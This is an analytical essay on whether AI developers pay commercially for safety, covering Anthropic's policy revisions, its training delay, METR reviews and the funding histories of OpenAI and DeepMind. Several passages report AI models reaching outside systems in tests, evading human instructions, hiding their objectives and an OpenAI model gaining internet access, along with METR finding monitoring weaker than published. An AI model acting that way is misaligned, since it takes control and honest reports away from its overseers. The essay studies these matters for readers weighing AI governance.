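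Anthropic may have lost more business by keeping Claude Fable 5 users' data for 30 days, which some businesses objected to. The most likely safety reason for keeping it is that some misuse becomes visible only over many conversations. Someone planning a cyberattack could ask 50 questions that each look harmless, and a filter that checked them one at a time might let them all through. A month of records gives the developer a better chance of seeing the pattern.

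For a hospital or a bank, the same records are a risk because they could leak, and because the customer may have promised its own clients that no supplier would keep their information. Keeping records to guard against misuse therefore makes the product worse at protecting privacy, which buyers rank near the top of their requirements. This is a serious problem for the idea that safety sells, because customers who want to protect their own data have a reason to choose a developer that does less to prevent misuse.

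Fable's sales can't show how strong this effect was, because the model was also expensive. Anthropic could learn more by offering a random group of vetted customers a version with shorter data retention at the same price.

In September 2025, Anthropic barred companies majority-owned by Chinese groups from using its services, wherever they operated. Its announcement, *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions*, argued that such companies could be legally required to share data or help intelligence services, and that they might use Claude for military purposes or to train competing models. An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the ban would cost the company revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

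If the loss was $200 million a year, it was about 4% of Anthropic's revenue for 2025. The Pentagon agreement, at $100 million a year, was less than 1% of the company's run-rate revenue when Amodei refused the new terms. So the less famous decision may have cost more relative to the company's size, at least leaving out the punishment that followed the refusal.

But the ban also served Anthropic's commercial interests. A customer that uses Claude's answers to train a cheaper rival can cost more in lost sales than it pays in fees. Even a developer with no interest in safety would have had some business reason to make the same decision, so the ban is weaker evidence that Anthropic is willing to sacrifice profit. Anthropic also enforced its rules imperfectly, since customers who broke them still supplied a noticeable share of its sales in 2026.

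### Pauses in training

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei argued that AI was advancing too fast for safety work to keep up and that developers should slow down. He wrote that Anthropic had tried to show that a company could "build carefully and succeed commercially". In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf pointed out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors at the time and preparing to sell its shares. A slowdown that applied to everyone might suit the leading company very well, but a company that slows down alone takes a much bigger commercial risk.

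On August 18, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026). It paused again from September 20 to October 1, when it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model had gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its frontier training now runs without live internet access.

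We can't learn much about customers from either pause. OpenAI kept selling its existing models, so customers had little to notice. Its share of business spending on Ramp fell in October, but its prices were falling too. An eleven-day pause would affect sales mainly when the next model arrived late, perhaps months afterwards. OpenAI also had no publicly traded shares whose price might have shown what investors thought.

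On November 30, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced that the company had postponed the main training of its next model from November to January. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) presents the delay as part of a broader plan to slow and regulate AI development. Anthropic wanted time to make the model harder to steal and to improve its alignment, meaning how well it follows people's intentions and values. The company may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

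Anthropic's decision to delay training its latest AI model surprised anyone who had taken its prospectus at face value. A month earlier, Mowshowitz had concluded from the prospectus that the company would accept outside evaluators unilaterally but would slow down only if the whole industry did. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reported that Amodei attributed the delay to a higher standard of safety and denied that any incident had caused it.

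*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened. At the offer price, a 7% rise would be worth about $105 billion. The rise is the best evidence so far that shareholders will tolerate a costly precaution, but it reflects only one morning's trading. Rumors had also circulated all weekend that Anthropic had found a way to defeat encryption. The company published results on a type of encryption the same day, and The Record's *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026) suggests that the results were less alarming than people had feared. Investors may have been reacting to that news, or to both announcements.

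Investors also had little to lose immediately. The delay doesn't affect the models Anthropic already sells (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). It might even have helped short-term profits by freeing computing power for customers. If the next model comes out six weeks late in 2027 and a rival takes some of Anthropic's business, investors may feel differently.

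The timing makes the delay a weaker test of how Anthropic behaves under financial pressure. The company had just completed the largest initial public offering on record, so it could easily afford to wait. A company that needed investors' money the following month might not delay training. Amodei wrote only that Anthropic had "recently decided" on the delay, so managers may have made the decision before the offering.

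The delay was also in Anthropic's interest. On the day its shares began trading, more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters, and a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, had recently declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. Several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company, and the delay might help it keep or hire people who share those researchers' concerns. None of this means that Amodei's stated reasons were false.

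Moving staff may set Anthropic back more than the delay in training. The company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, and it is moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, thought readers should count these moves as sacrifices too. They could slow Anthropic's progress long after training resumes.

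Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, it would lose half of it. But *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

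These estimates are compatible, because a developer can lose six weeks to its rivals without slowing the field by nearly that much. The rivals keep working, and Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research. As in the economic models, Anthropic loses ground by delaying while everyone shares the small benefit. However, the estimate of two to three days covers only when dangerous capabilities arrive. It doesn't measure whether the next Claude will be better aligned or harder to steal, which were Anthropic's main reasons for waiting. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts rather than argues that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job, so readers may reasonably doubt how much six weeks of extra work will achieve.

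In another part of the plan, Amodei wants developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic has decided that it can try this alone, but for only 14 days. The difference gives a rough idea of how much competition restrains Anthropic, though commercial pressure may not explain all of it, because a shorter trial is a sensible way to begin.

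### Tests that went wrong

If customers choose Anthropic for its caution, evidence of carelessness should reduce its sales. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that some of its models had reached outside systems during misconfigured tests. Ortutay describes growing pressure on the AI industry after several cases in which models appeared to evade human instructions. There is no public evidence that customers left over Anthropic's disclosure, and the number of businesses on Ramp paying the company was still rising in October.

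Anthropic also warned investors in its prospectus that its models might operate outside its "intended controls" and had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives. Investors still bought $81 billion of its shares in the initial offering. Some may have believed that Anthropic would deal with these problems, while others probably read the warnings as legal caution.

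Customers had understandable reasons not to react. An accident in a developer's test doesn't interrupt a bank's document checks, and switching to OpenAI would have meant choosing a supplier whose own research model had got onto the internet. The economic models predict this lack of reaction when most of the possible harm would fall on others.

The lack of a visible reaction counts against the stronger claim, that safety helps to win customers. It isn't conclusive, because Anthropic doesn't publish why customers leave, and some customers may have given it credit for being open. It is also somewhat encouraging, because if disclosing an incident loses a developer few sales, the developer has less reason to keep the next one secret.

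### Costs and gains compared

In this table, confidence means how firmly the evidence connects the cost or gain to the decision or incident.

| Event | Cost | Gain | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's terms, February 2026 | Agreement worth up to $200 million; Anthropic feared losing billions more | Possibly goodwill and new subscribers; no known business contracts | High for the lost agreement, low for the rest |
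| Limited release of Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Unknown sales while few rivals had similar models | Closer ties with governments and infrastructure operators | Low for the size of either |
| Fable's 30-day data retention, summer 2026 | Resistance from some businesses; amount unknown | Probably better detection of misuse | Moderate that it cost sales, low for how much |
| Bar on Chinese-owned customers, September 2025 | Low hundreds of millions of dollars, by Anthropic's own estimate | Some protection against copying | Moderate |
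| OpenAI's pauses, August and September 2026 | Up to two weeks of some training each time | Time to improve containment; no known sales | High that training stopped, low for any effect on sales |
| Anthropic's training delay, November 2026 | At least six weeks on its next model | Shares up about 7% that morning | High for the delay, low that it caused the rise |
| Anthropic's models reach outside systems in tests, 2026 | No visible loss of customers | Possibly some credit for openness | Low, because Anthropic doesn't publish why customers leave |

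## The record of safety commitments as revenue grew

Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that Anthropic's run-rate revenue grew tenfold in each of the three years to February 2026, when it reached $14 billion. That implies revenue of about $14 million in early 2023. Over roughly the same period, Anthropic repeatedly rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, its main public promise about catastrophic risk. If commercial success makes a developer less careful, those revisions should show some sign of it.

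Not every revision weakened a promise. A revision weakens a promise if the old wording would have required Anthropic to do something burdensome in some situation and the new wording wouldn't. For example, changing a promise to test models "every three months" to "every six months" weakens it, even if six months is more sensible, whereas changing "regularly" to "every six months" makes it more precise.

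### How the policy changed

In the first version of the policy, Anthropic promised to pause training or delay a release whenever its models' abilities exceeded what its safeguards could handle. It would not excuse a dangerous model on the grounds that rivals' models were just as dangerous, because that could start a "race to the bottom". It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming a British government proposal, called the promise to pause perhaps the most notable part of the policy.

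Anthropic repeated its central promise, not to train or release dangerous models without adequate safeguards, in the 2024 and 2025 versions of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. But it changed many of the details, and in February 2026 it changed the central promise as well. The table draws mainly on the changelog in the July 2026 version, which Anthropic still listed as current in December.

| Date | Before | After | Anthropic's reason | Competition mentioned? | Effect |
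|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Full tests after every three months of improvements to a model | After every six months | Frequent tests left too little time for thorough ones | No | Weaker |
| October 2024 | Stronger safeguards once a model shows early signs of being able to copy itself and survive unaided | More tests at that point, and faster preparation of safeguards | Such early signs don't justify the stronger safeguards | No | Weaker |
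| October 2024 | No threshold for models that greatly speed up AI research | Stronger security for such models | AI could advance faster than anyone can test it | No | Stronger |
| March 2025 | Write tests for the next danger level before training models at the current one | Review every threshold when safeguards go up a level | Abilities don't arrive in neat levels | No | Weaker |
| May 2025 | Guard against theft by all insiders except the most sophisticated state-backed ones | No need to guard against any sophisticated or state-backed insider | Few employees could steal a model, and theft isn't the likeliest route to harm | No | Weaker |
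| February 2026 | Pause if safeguards fall behind, whatever rivals do | Promise to delay only in situations that depend on rivals | A careful developer that pauses alone may make the world less safe | Yes | Weaker |
| February 2026 | No regular report on overall risk | A public report every three to six months, with outside review in some cases | Earlier, less systematic reports had proved useful | No | Stronger |
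| April 2026 | The Long-Term Benefit Trust has no say over outside reviews | The trust can request one and must approve the reviewers | None given | No | Stronger |
| July 2026 | All staff with regular clearance see the full risk report | At least 200 employees see it | Some material is too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company | No | Weaker |

Most of the reasons given in 2024 and 2025 are plausible. A team that has to run a full set of tests every three months may well run worse tests. But the changelog doesn't mention that Anthropic also dropped its promise to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. That promise would matter much more today, now that the company has signed contracts for hundreds of billions of dollars of computing power. Critics also noticed that the promise to write tests one level ahead had disappeared in October 2024, five months before Anthropic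 acknowledged dropping it.

The May 2025 change looks the most suspicious, because Anthropic made it about a week before releasing Claude Opus 4, the first model that needed the stricter safeguards. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher who has worked with Anthropic, thought the change might significantly reduce the security required. Anthropic's reason isn't absurd, since someone planning a biological attack would probably find it easier to trick a public chatbot than to bribe an engineer. However, an employee who stole the model and published it would give anyone planning such an attack a copy without filters.

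### Why Anthropic stopped promising to pause alone

Anthropic gave several reasons for rewriting the policy in February 2026. Its danger thresholds had proved ambiguous. Claude passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that it was high. Laboratory trials took so long that newer models were available before the trials finished. The American government had become more interested in competitiveness than safety. No single company could implement some of the safeguards that the old policy might have required. The research organization RAND judged that protecting a model from the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

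In the new policy itself, Anthropic argued mainly that if one developer pauses while careless ones carry on, the careless ones set the pace and the developer that paused loses its ability to do safety research.

This argument depends on what customers do during the pause. Suppose 100 customers use AI, and 40 of them use Anthropic's. If each Anthropic customer adds half a unit of risk and each of the others adds one, the total is 80 units. If Anthropic shut down and all 40 moved to rivals, the total would rise to 100. If fewer than 20 moved and the rest stopped using AI, the total would fall. A real pause would hold back only new models, so many customers would presumably keep using the old ones for a while. The argument is therefore stronger against a two-year pause than a two-month one, but Anthropic withdrew its unconditional promise for both.

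The company still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that cross its threshold for automating AI research. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If all competitors with such models can make strong safety cases, it will match their precautions before going ahead.

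That leaves out the situation people worry about most, a close race against a rival with poor safeguards. The economic models predict that developers will cut corners in such a race, and leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. So Anthropic has retained the promise where a delay would harm it least. It says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, and its training delay in November shows that it sometimes will. But "strongly consider" is a statement of intent, so nobody could show that the company had broken it.

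Anthropic never had to pause under its old promise. It put the stricter safeguards in place for Claude Opus 4 at what it called reasonable cost, and it replaced the promise before reaching the higher levels that might have forced it to stop. We therefore don't know whether it would have kept the promise. Defenders can fairly say that announcing the change was more honest than defining those levels so loosely that any model would pass, an option Anthropic says it rejected.

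The new policy also relies on public goals that Anthropic isn't bound to meet, though it has met at least one. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that in October 2026 the company finished an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons filters, almost three months ahead of schedule. The goal was for the system to do at least as well as all the outsiders Anthropic pays to look for such weaknesses. Anthropic set this goal, ran the comparison and judged the result itself, so the achievement is encouraging mainly as evidence that it still puts resources into this work.

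### METR's reviews

METR, then called ARC Evals, helped invent this kind of policy, and it now checks some of Anthropic's claims. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argued that there was little risk of catastrophe from misaligned models, partly because the company's models were unlikely to be good at acting covertly. The report listed as a limitation that the models might be better at this than the company believed.

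METR's *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a disaster. METR gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

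METR's agreement that the risk is low tells us little about how well Anthropic has aligned its models, because a model that wanted to cause a catastrophe but lacked the ability would also be low-risk. The conclusion will stop being reassuring as the models become more capable. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. A customer or investor who read only the public report would have come away with too favorable an impression.

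In November, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Using internal data, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. It also found that Anthropic's August report had understated the acceleration. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) contrasted this pace with Amodei's calls for the industry to slow down.

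Twice the normal pace is also roughly Anthropic's threshold for automated research. If a normal year's progress is equivalent to a ninefold increase in computing power, twice the pace means an 81-fold increase. In July, Anthropic had clarified that a model that sped up research wouldn't cross the threshold if something else slowed progress enough to keep the overall pace constant. A suspicious reader might have thought Anthropic was preparing never to admit that a model had crossed it.

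But on November 10, Anthropic announced in its amended prospectus that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. This counts in its favor, because the company was about to sell shares and had an obvious reason to delay the announcement. The policy requires outside review of a heavily redacted risk report once a model crosses the threshold. It isn't clear whether that requirement applies yet, since the announcement concerned future models.

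Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative about the acceleration, because it thought publication could speed up other developers. That may be a good reason, but a company that only wanted to protect its trade secrets would have redacted the same material. Outsiders have to take METR's word for what the redacted evidence contains.

Anthropic has at least made such checks easier. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, reports that Amodei promised evaluators permanent access in September. This commitment is stronger than any in the 2023 policy, and METR's criticism suggests that outside evaluators are willing to use their access to embarrass the company.

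### What insiders have said

Shortly before Anthropic published the rewritten policy, Amodei told the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel that the pressure to survive was "just incredible". He said Anthropic made things harder for itself with "all this safety stuff", which he thought it did more of than other companies, and that it was trying to sustain its tenfold yearly growth. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Amodei said at another time that Anthropic would "lose and stop existing as a company" if it sat on the sidelines.

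These remarks are good evidence that the pressure exists, since chief executives don't usually volunteer that their values are under strain, but they aren't evidence that it changed any particular decision. The remarks were also partly flattering to Anthropic, because they implied that the company has values to keep.

People who leave can speak more freely, but others don't always describe their reasons for leaving accurately. In September 2026, Anderson Cooper asked Amodei on television whether AI could kill all humans. Amodei said in reply that the concerns of Jacob Coxon, who had recently resigned, weren't mainly about Anthropic. *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026) reports that Coxon rejected this description almost immediately. People who leave are also a biased sample, because the most worried employees are the most likely to resign. Those who stay own shares that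 would lose value if they persuaded the public that Anthropic was reckless.

The sharpest conflict between a developer and its safety staff has been at OpenAI, which announced on October 9, 2026 that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". OpenAI said an investigation found they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. According to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. The three also feared that OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged other staff from disagreeing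 openly about safety.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right without knowing what the researchers shared and what they had permission to share. Both could be partly true, because a company can enforce a genuine confidentiality rule more strictly against people whose work is inconvenient. Either way, other employees now have a reason to be careful when they talk to evaluators, who often need employees to tell them where to look.

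### The case against trusting Anthropic

Critics in the safety movement argue that nobody should trust Anthropic to put safety first unless it adopts governance that its leaders can't work around. Their case starts with what Amodei told people privately in the company's early years and also covers the policy revisions.

The early investor Dustin Moskovitz believed that Anthropic had a policy of not advancing the frontier of AI. The pseudonymous writer Gwern spoke to Amodei in October 2022 and got a similar impression, that Anthropic would build the best models it could for research but sell only second-best ones. In March 2024, Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which it presented as an advance on the frontier. Some employees have since said that holding back was a strategy at the time and never a commitment.

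No one has produced a written promise, so this may have been a misunderstanding. But it's hard to see how Anthropic could have kept to such a strategy and still built its present business, which depends on selling its newest models. Of everything the critics list, the assurance people thought they had heard conflicts most directly with selling to companies.

The critics also accuse Anthropic of lobbying against the kind of regulation it supports in public. In July 2023, Amodei told the Senate that the law should require tests and audits of advanced models. A year later, California was considering SB 1047, a bill that would have let the state sue a developer over inadequate safety plans before any disaster. Anthropic objected that best practices were still unsettled and proposed holding companies responsible for actual catastrophes instead. By the critics' count, legislators fully accepted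 five of Anthropic's nine requested changes and partly accepted three, but the company never formally supported the bill.

Anthropic's objection to SB 1047 was reasonable as a claim about a young field, but it is much weaker as a way to deal with catastrophes because no developer could pay for the damage from the worst ones.

The company's severance agreements are a smaller matter but perhaps a more revealing one, because Anthropic fixed them only after outsiders exposed the problem. Some agreements barred departing employees from criticizing Anthropic and from mentioning that they had agreed not to. In July 2024, Anthropic announced that it was removing such terms, after the LessWrong administrator Oliver Habryka had written about them publicly and two months after a similar scandal at OpenAI. Its current scaling policy forbids agreements that would stop people from raising safety concerns.

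### The replies

Amodei answered a similar list of charges in October 2026, this time from Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei listed nine decisions from the past year that he said had hurt Anthropic commercially but made AI safer. For example, Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February but didn't make them generally available until June, when it had better safeguards against cyberattacks. Amodei thought the delay had probably lost Anthropic much of a several-month lead. He also listed Anthropic's role in passing SB 53, a later California safety law, and said the company had argued for a stronger version.

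Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have better handled three matters Calvin raised. The first was a letter to Congress that blamed misconfigured tests, rather than misaligned goals, for incidents in which Claude had attacked outside systems. The second was a draft bill that would have overridden much state law on AI, and the third was a comment that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei defended the changes to the scaling policy as necessary for flexibility.

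Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, accepts that Amodei's nine decisions were costly and were not schemes, though he thinks other considerations forced the company to make several of them. He concludes that a company can be the best available alternative and still be "insufficient to meet the moment". That seems a fair reading of the evidence, and it is probably about as favorable as an independent commentator can be.

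But the nine decisions don't fully answer the critics, whose complaint is mostly about whether Anthropic keeps its promises. A company can make voluntary sacrifices and still be unreliable about that. The sacrifices show that Anthropic's leaders currently care about safety, but not that a written promise would hold them, or their successors, if they changed their minds.

So8res makes a different objection, which would apply even if Anthropic had kept every promise. He argues that anyone who builds dangerous technology because others would build it anyway has a duty to do everything possible to change those circumstances. He published this on November 19. Eleven days later, Anthropic delayed training its next model. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company also paused the general release of new frontier models.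 Amodei's essay that day argued for slowing the whole industry, so he seems to accept at least part of the duty.

### Did rivals follow Anthropic?

Anthropic's best defense of its commercial strategy is that its example leads other developers to behave better. When it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic claimed that the original had encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar frameworks within a few months. OpenAI published its first version in December 2023, three months after Anthropic's, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024.

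The order of events doesn't show why the developers adopted similar frameworks, because they may have copied one another or responded to the same conditions. By 2023 all three had quickly improving models and access to the same research. Anthropic credited ARC Evals with developing the general framework and mentioned government proposals in Britain, the European Union and the United States. Google DeepMind published its version in the month of the Seoul AI summit, where leading developers promised governments that they would publish such frameworks. Dubach's suspicion that shared regulatory pressure explains the resemblance is therefore at least as plausible as Anthropic's account.

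Better evidence would be a rival copying a detail that only Anthropic used and that no government or research group had asked for. Filters for biological weapons might be an example, since Anthropic says that some companies have adopted ones similar to its own, but any developer that found its model giving dangerous answers about biology might think of a filter. Internal records would help more. Records showing that OpenAI's staff argued for a safeguard in 2023 because Anthropic had one, for example, would be real evidence of a race to the top.

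On one important point, OpenAI may have influenced Anthropic. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, as revised in April 2025, allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Ten months later, Anthropic made its own promise to pause depend on rivals. Anthropic may not have been copying, for the same reasons that OpenAI may not have been copying Anthropic in 2023. But if the earlier resemblance counts as a race to the top, this one should probably count as a step in the other direction.

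The argument that Anthropic influenced governments is stronger. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research center GovAI, describes these company frameworks as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. These laws can apply to developers that would never have copied Anthropic voluntarily. They also make the original question harder to test, because a developer that publishes a framework now may only be obeying the law.

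The commercial version of the race, in which rivals improve their safeguards because safety sells, has much less support. According to Constantin, Amodei complained that rivals sometimes use Anthropic's strict biology filters to sell against it. In that case, at least, Anthropic's caution gave competitors a reason to be less strict.

### Did commercial pressure change the promises?

Anthropic's revenue grew about a thousandfold while it was revising its safety policy, but its models' abilities, its staff and its rivals' spending also grew, and any of these changes could have made the old promises harder to keep.

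In February 2026, Anthropic raised $30 billion, Amodei described the commercial pressure as incredible, and Hegseth threatened to blacklist the company on the same day that it published its new policy. These events are too close together to tell us much about whether investors, growth or the Pentagon prompted the change. The roadmap goal that Anthropic later met early is dated February 19, five days before Hegseth's ultimatum, so the company had clearly started on the new policy by then. That makes the ultimatum an unlikely cause, but the broader dispute with the Pentagon had been going on since the previous fall.

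A changed promise is better evidence of commercial pressure if the change saves the company money, comes just before the promise would have applied and has no good safety reason behind it. The insider-theft change of May 2025 fits on timing and probably on money, but its safety reason is arguable. The longer interval between tests probably saved money, but it may have produced better tests. The removal of Anthropic's promise to make sure it could afford a pause fits best, because the company gave no reason and went on to sign enormous contracts. Even there, someone might have thought the sentence was redundant.

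Anthropic gave competition as a reason for changing its promise to pause. But competition is not the same as pressure from investors. A laboratory funded entirely by donations would also have to ask whether pausing alone would hand the lead to someone more careless. Investors and customers add to that problem because falling behind would cost a commercial developer money, and they give managers a reason to find the argument against pausing convincing. Finding out how much they add would require looking at developers that face the same rivals but get their money in other ways.

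## Developers with other funding: what their histories show

Several safety-focused developers have relied on donors, a single corporate owner, or investors willing to wait for a product. Another company sells safety tools rather than general-purpose models.

| Developer | Who has paid for it | What it has sold to companies | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Donors, then Microsoft and other investors | Access to its models, ChatGPT and coding agents | Public benefit corporation under a foundation |
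| DeepMind | Venture capital, then Google | Services to Google's own businesses, now Gemini | Google's main AI division |
| Safe Superintelligence | Venture capital and Nvidia | Nothing | About 50 staff and no published research |
| Conjecture | A little venture capital | Transcription and workflow software | Founding chief executive has stepped down |
| Goodfire | Venture capital | Tools for examining AI models | Valued at $1.25 billion in February |

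### OpenAI outgrows three structures

OpenAI moved to a capped-profit company in 2019 both to pay for computing power and to attract researchers whom Google could pay in valuable shares. A nonprofit has no shares to give, but the new company could offer its staff equity much as a start-up does. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July and had committed about $13 billion by 2023. It also supplied OpenAI's computing power and sold OpenAI's models to its own business customers.

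OpenAI's well-known cap on investor returns, 100 times the money invested, applied only to the first round. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* explains that OpenAI negotiated a separate cap with each later investor, and that Altman said in 2021 that the cap was in "single digits now". So once OpenAI had a promising product, investors accepted terms that left more for the nonprofit. But the caps were reportedly due to rise by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate, a cap of 10 times would double within four years and exceed 60 times within ten.

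OpenAI's nonprofit board still formally controlled the company when it dismissed Altman in November 2023 for not being "consistently candid" with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Many had also been about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at roughly $86 billion, so the equity OpenAI had created to attract staff now gave them a reason to oppose the board. The board had the votes to keep Altman out, but doing so might have left the company with few employees.

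OpenAI's board crisis is better evidence that a board can lack practical power than that investors defeated a board's attempt to protect safety. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) describes a dispute between Altman and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, who wanted slower and safer development. But the law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the episode for OpenAI, blamed a breakdown in trust and ruled out concerns about product safety or the pace of development as causes. The board also never explained itself well, so employees had reasons other than money to side with Altman.

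In July 2023 OpenAI promised its "superalignment" team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to work out how to control AI systems smarter than people. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Products need the same chips as safety research, so when customers want more computing power than a developer has, it has to limit either their use or its researchers' use.

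Investors in OpenAI's October 2024 round had a contractual right to ask for their money back if the company didn't restructure within two years. A much larger 2025 round led by the Japanese company SoftBank had a similar condition. The two deals reportedly put $26.6 billion at stake. OpenAI first proposed to end the nonprofit's control, then backed down in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Its chair, Taylor, said in *Statement on OpenAI's Nonprofit and PBC* that the revised plan would still let OpenAI raise the capital it needed.

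OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 turned the company into a public benefit corporation and removed the profit caps. Microsoft got a 27% stake worth about $135 billion, according to Fortune (2025). The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control and got a 26% stake worth about $130 billion.

Whether the nonprofit got a good deal depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. Suppose the caps on investors' and employees' returns had totaled $300 billion, with everything beyond that going to the nonprofit, and that the foundation's stake stays at 26%.

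| Total paid to all owners | Nonprofit's share with caps | Foundation's share without caps |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $0 | $26 billion |
| $300 billion | $0 | $78 billion |
| $1 trillion | $700 billion | $260 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4.7 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

In this example, the foundation is better off without caps until payments reach about $405 billion. Above that, it is much worse off without them, and OpenAI had created the caps for that case, in which AI makes its owners extremely rich. *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) adds that the foundation will get more shares if OpenAI reaches a valuation milestone, though selling new shares to investors would reduce the foundation's percentage.

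The foundation's ordinary shares also give it a financial reason to want growth. OpenAI presents this as an advantage because it ties the company's mission to its commercial success. But if a delayed model reduced OpenAI's value by 10%, the foundation would have $13 billion less to give away. Anthropic's trustees have no comparable stake in their company.

### DeepMind and its only customer

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Legg was already warning about the dangers of advanced AI, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds work on those dangers, was an early investor. Google bought the company in 2014 for a reported £400 million. As part of the deal, the founders got Google to promise an ethics board and a ban on military uses of their technology. Google never published who sat on the board.

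DeepMind's leaders then spent years asking for more independence. Parmy Olson reported in The Wall Street Journal in May 2021 that they had sought a legal structure like those nonprofits use, because they didn't think a single company should control very powerful AI. Google ended the talks. DeepMind's finances gave it little bargaining power. It lost £477 million in 2019, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, wrote off £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debt. The founders' main leverage was that they and their researchers could leave.

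DeepMind showed Google that its research had practical uses. In 2016 it announced that its software had cut the energy used for cooling Google's data centers by up to 40%, and the next year its speech model began providing voices for Google Assistant. DeepMind's revenue rose from £266 million in 2019 to £826 million in 2020, when it reported its first profit, of about £44 million.

That profit is poor evidence for the business claim, because nearly all of the revenue came from other parts of Alphabet. If Google had paid £100 million less for the same work, DeepMind would have made a loss, but Alphabet as a whole would have been no richer or poorer. An outside customer can refuse a price it thinks is too high, but DeepMind and its buyer had the same owner.

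DeepMind also made Streams, an app that alerted clinicians at London's Royal Free Hospital to patients with signs of kidney damage. To reassure the public, DeepMind appointed independent reviewers, who could publish criticism of its health work, and said it would never link patients' records to Google's products. In November 2018, it announced that the Streams team would move to Google. Google said hospitals would still control their data, but the move ended the review panel.

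In April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory. The combined division, Google DeepMind, makes the Gemini models, which Google sells to businesses. In February 2025 Google dropped its public pledge not to build AI for weapons or surveillance. The following month it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it didn't publish a safety report on the model until several weeks later. Sixty British legislators later accused the company of breaking its commitments. Google said it had kept them.

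DeepMind has not had to raise money from outside investors since 2014, so such investors can't be the direct cause of this behavior. Rivalry seems a more likely cause, which fits Anthropic's claim that competition, rather than investors, made its old promise to pause impractical. But Google has its own shareholders and cloud customers, who may have pressured DeepMind indirectly through Google.

A rich owner can also be patient. Google paid for DeepMind's work on AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and DeepMind published millions of the predictions for anyone to use. That would have been hard to justify to an investor who needed a return within five years. But this research threatened none of Google's plans, and Google was much less accommodating when DeepMind asked to limit Google's control.

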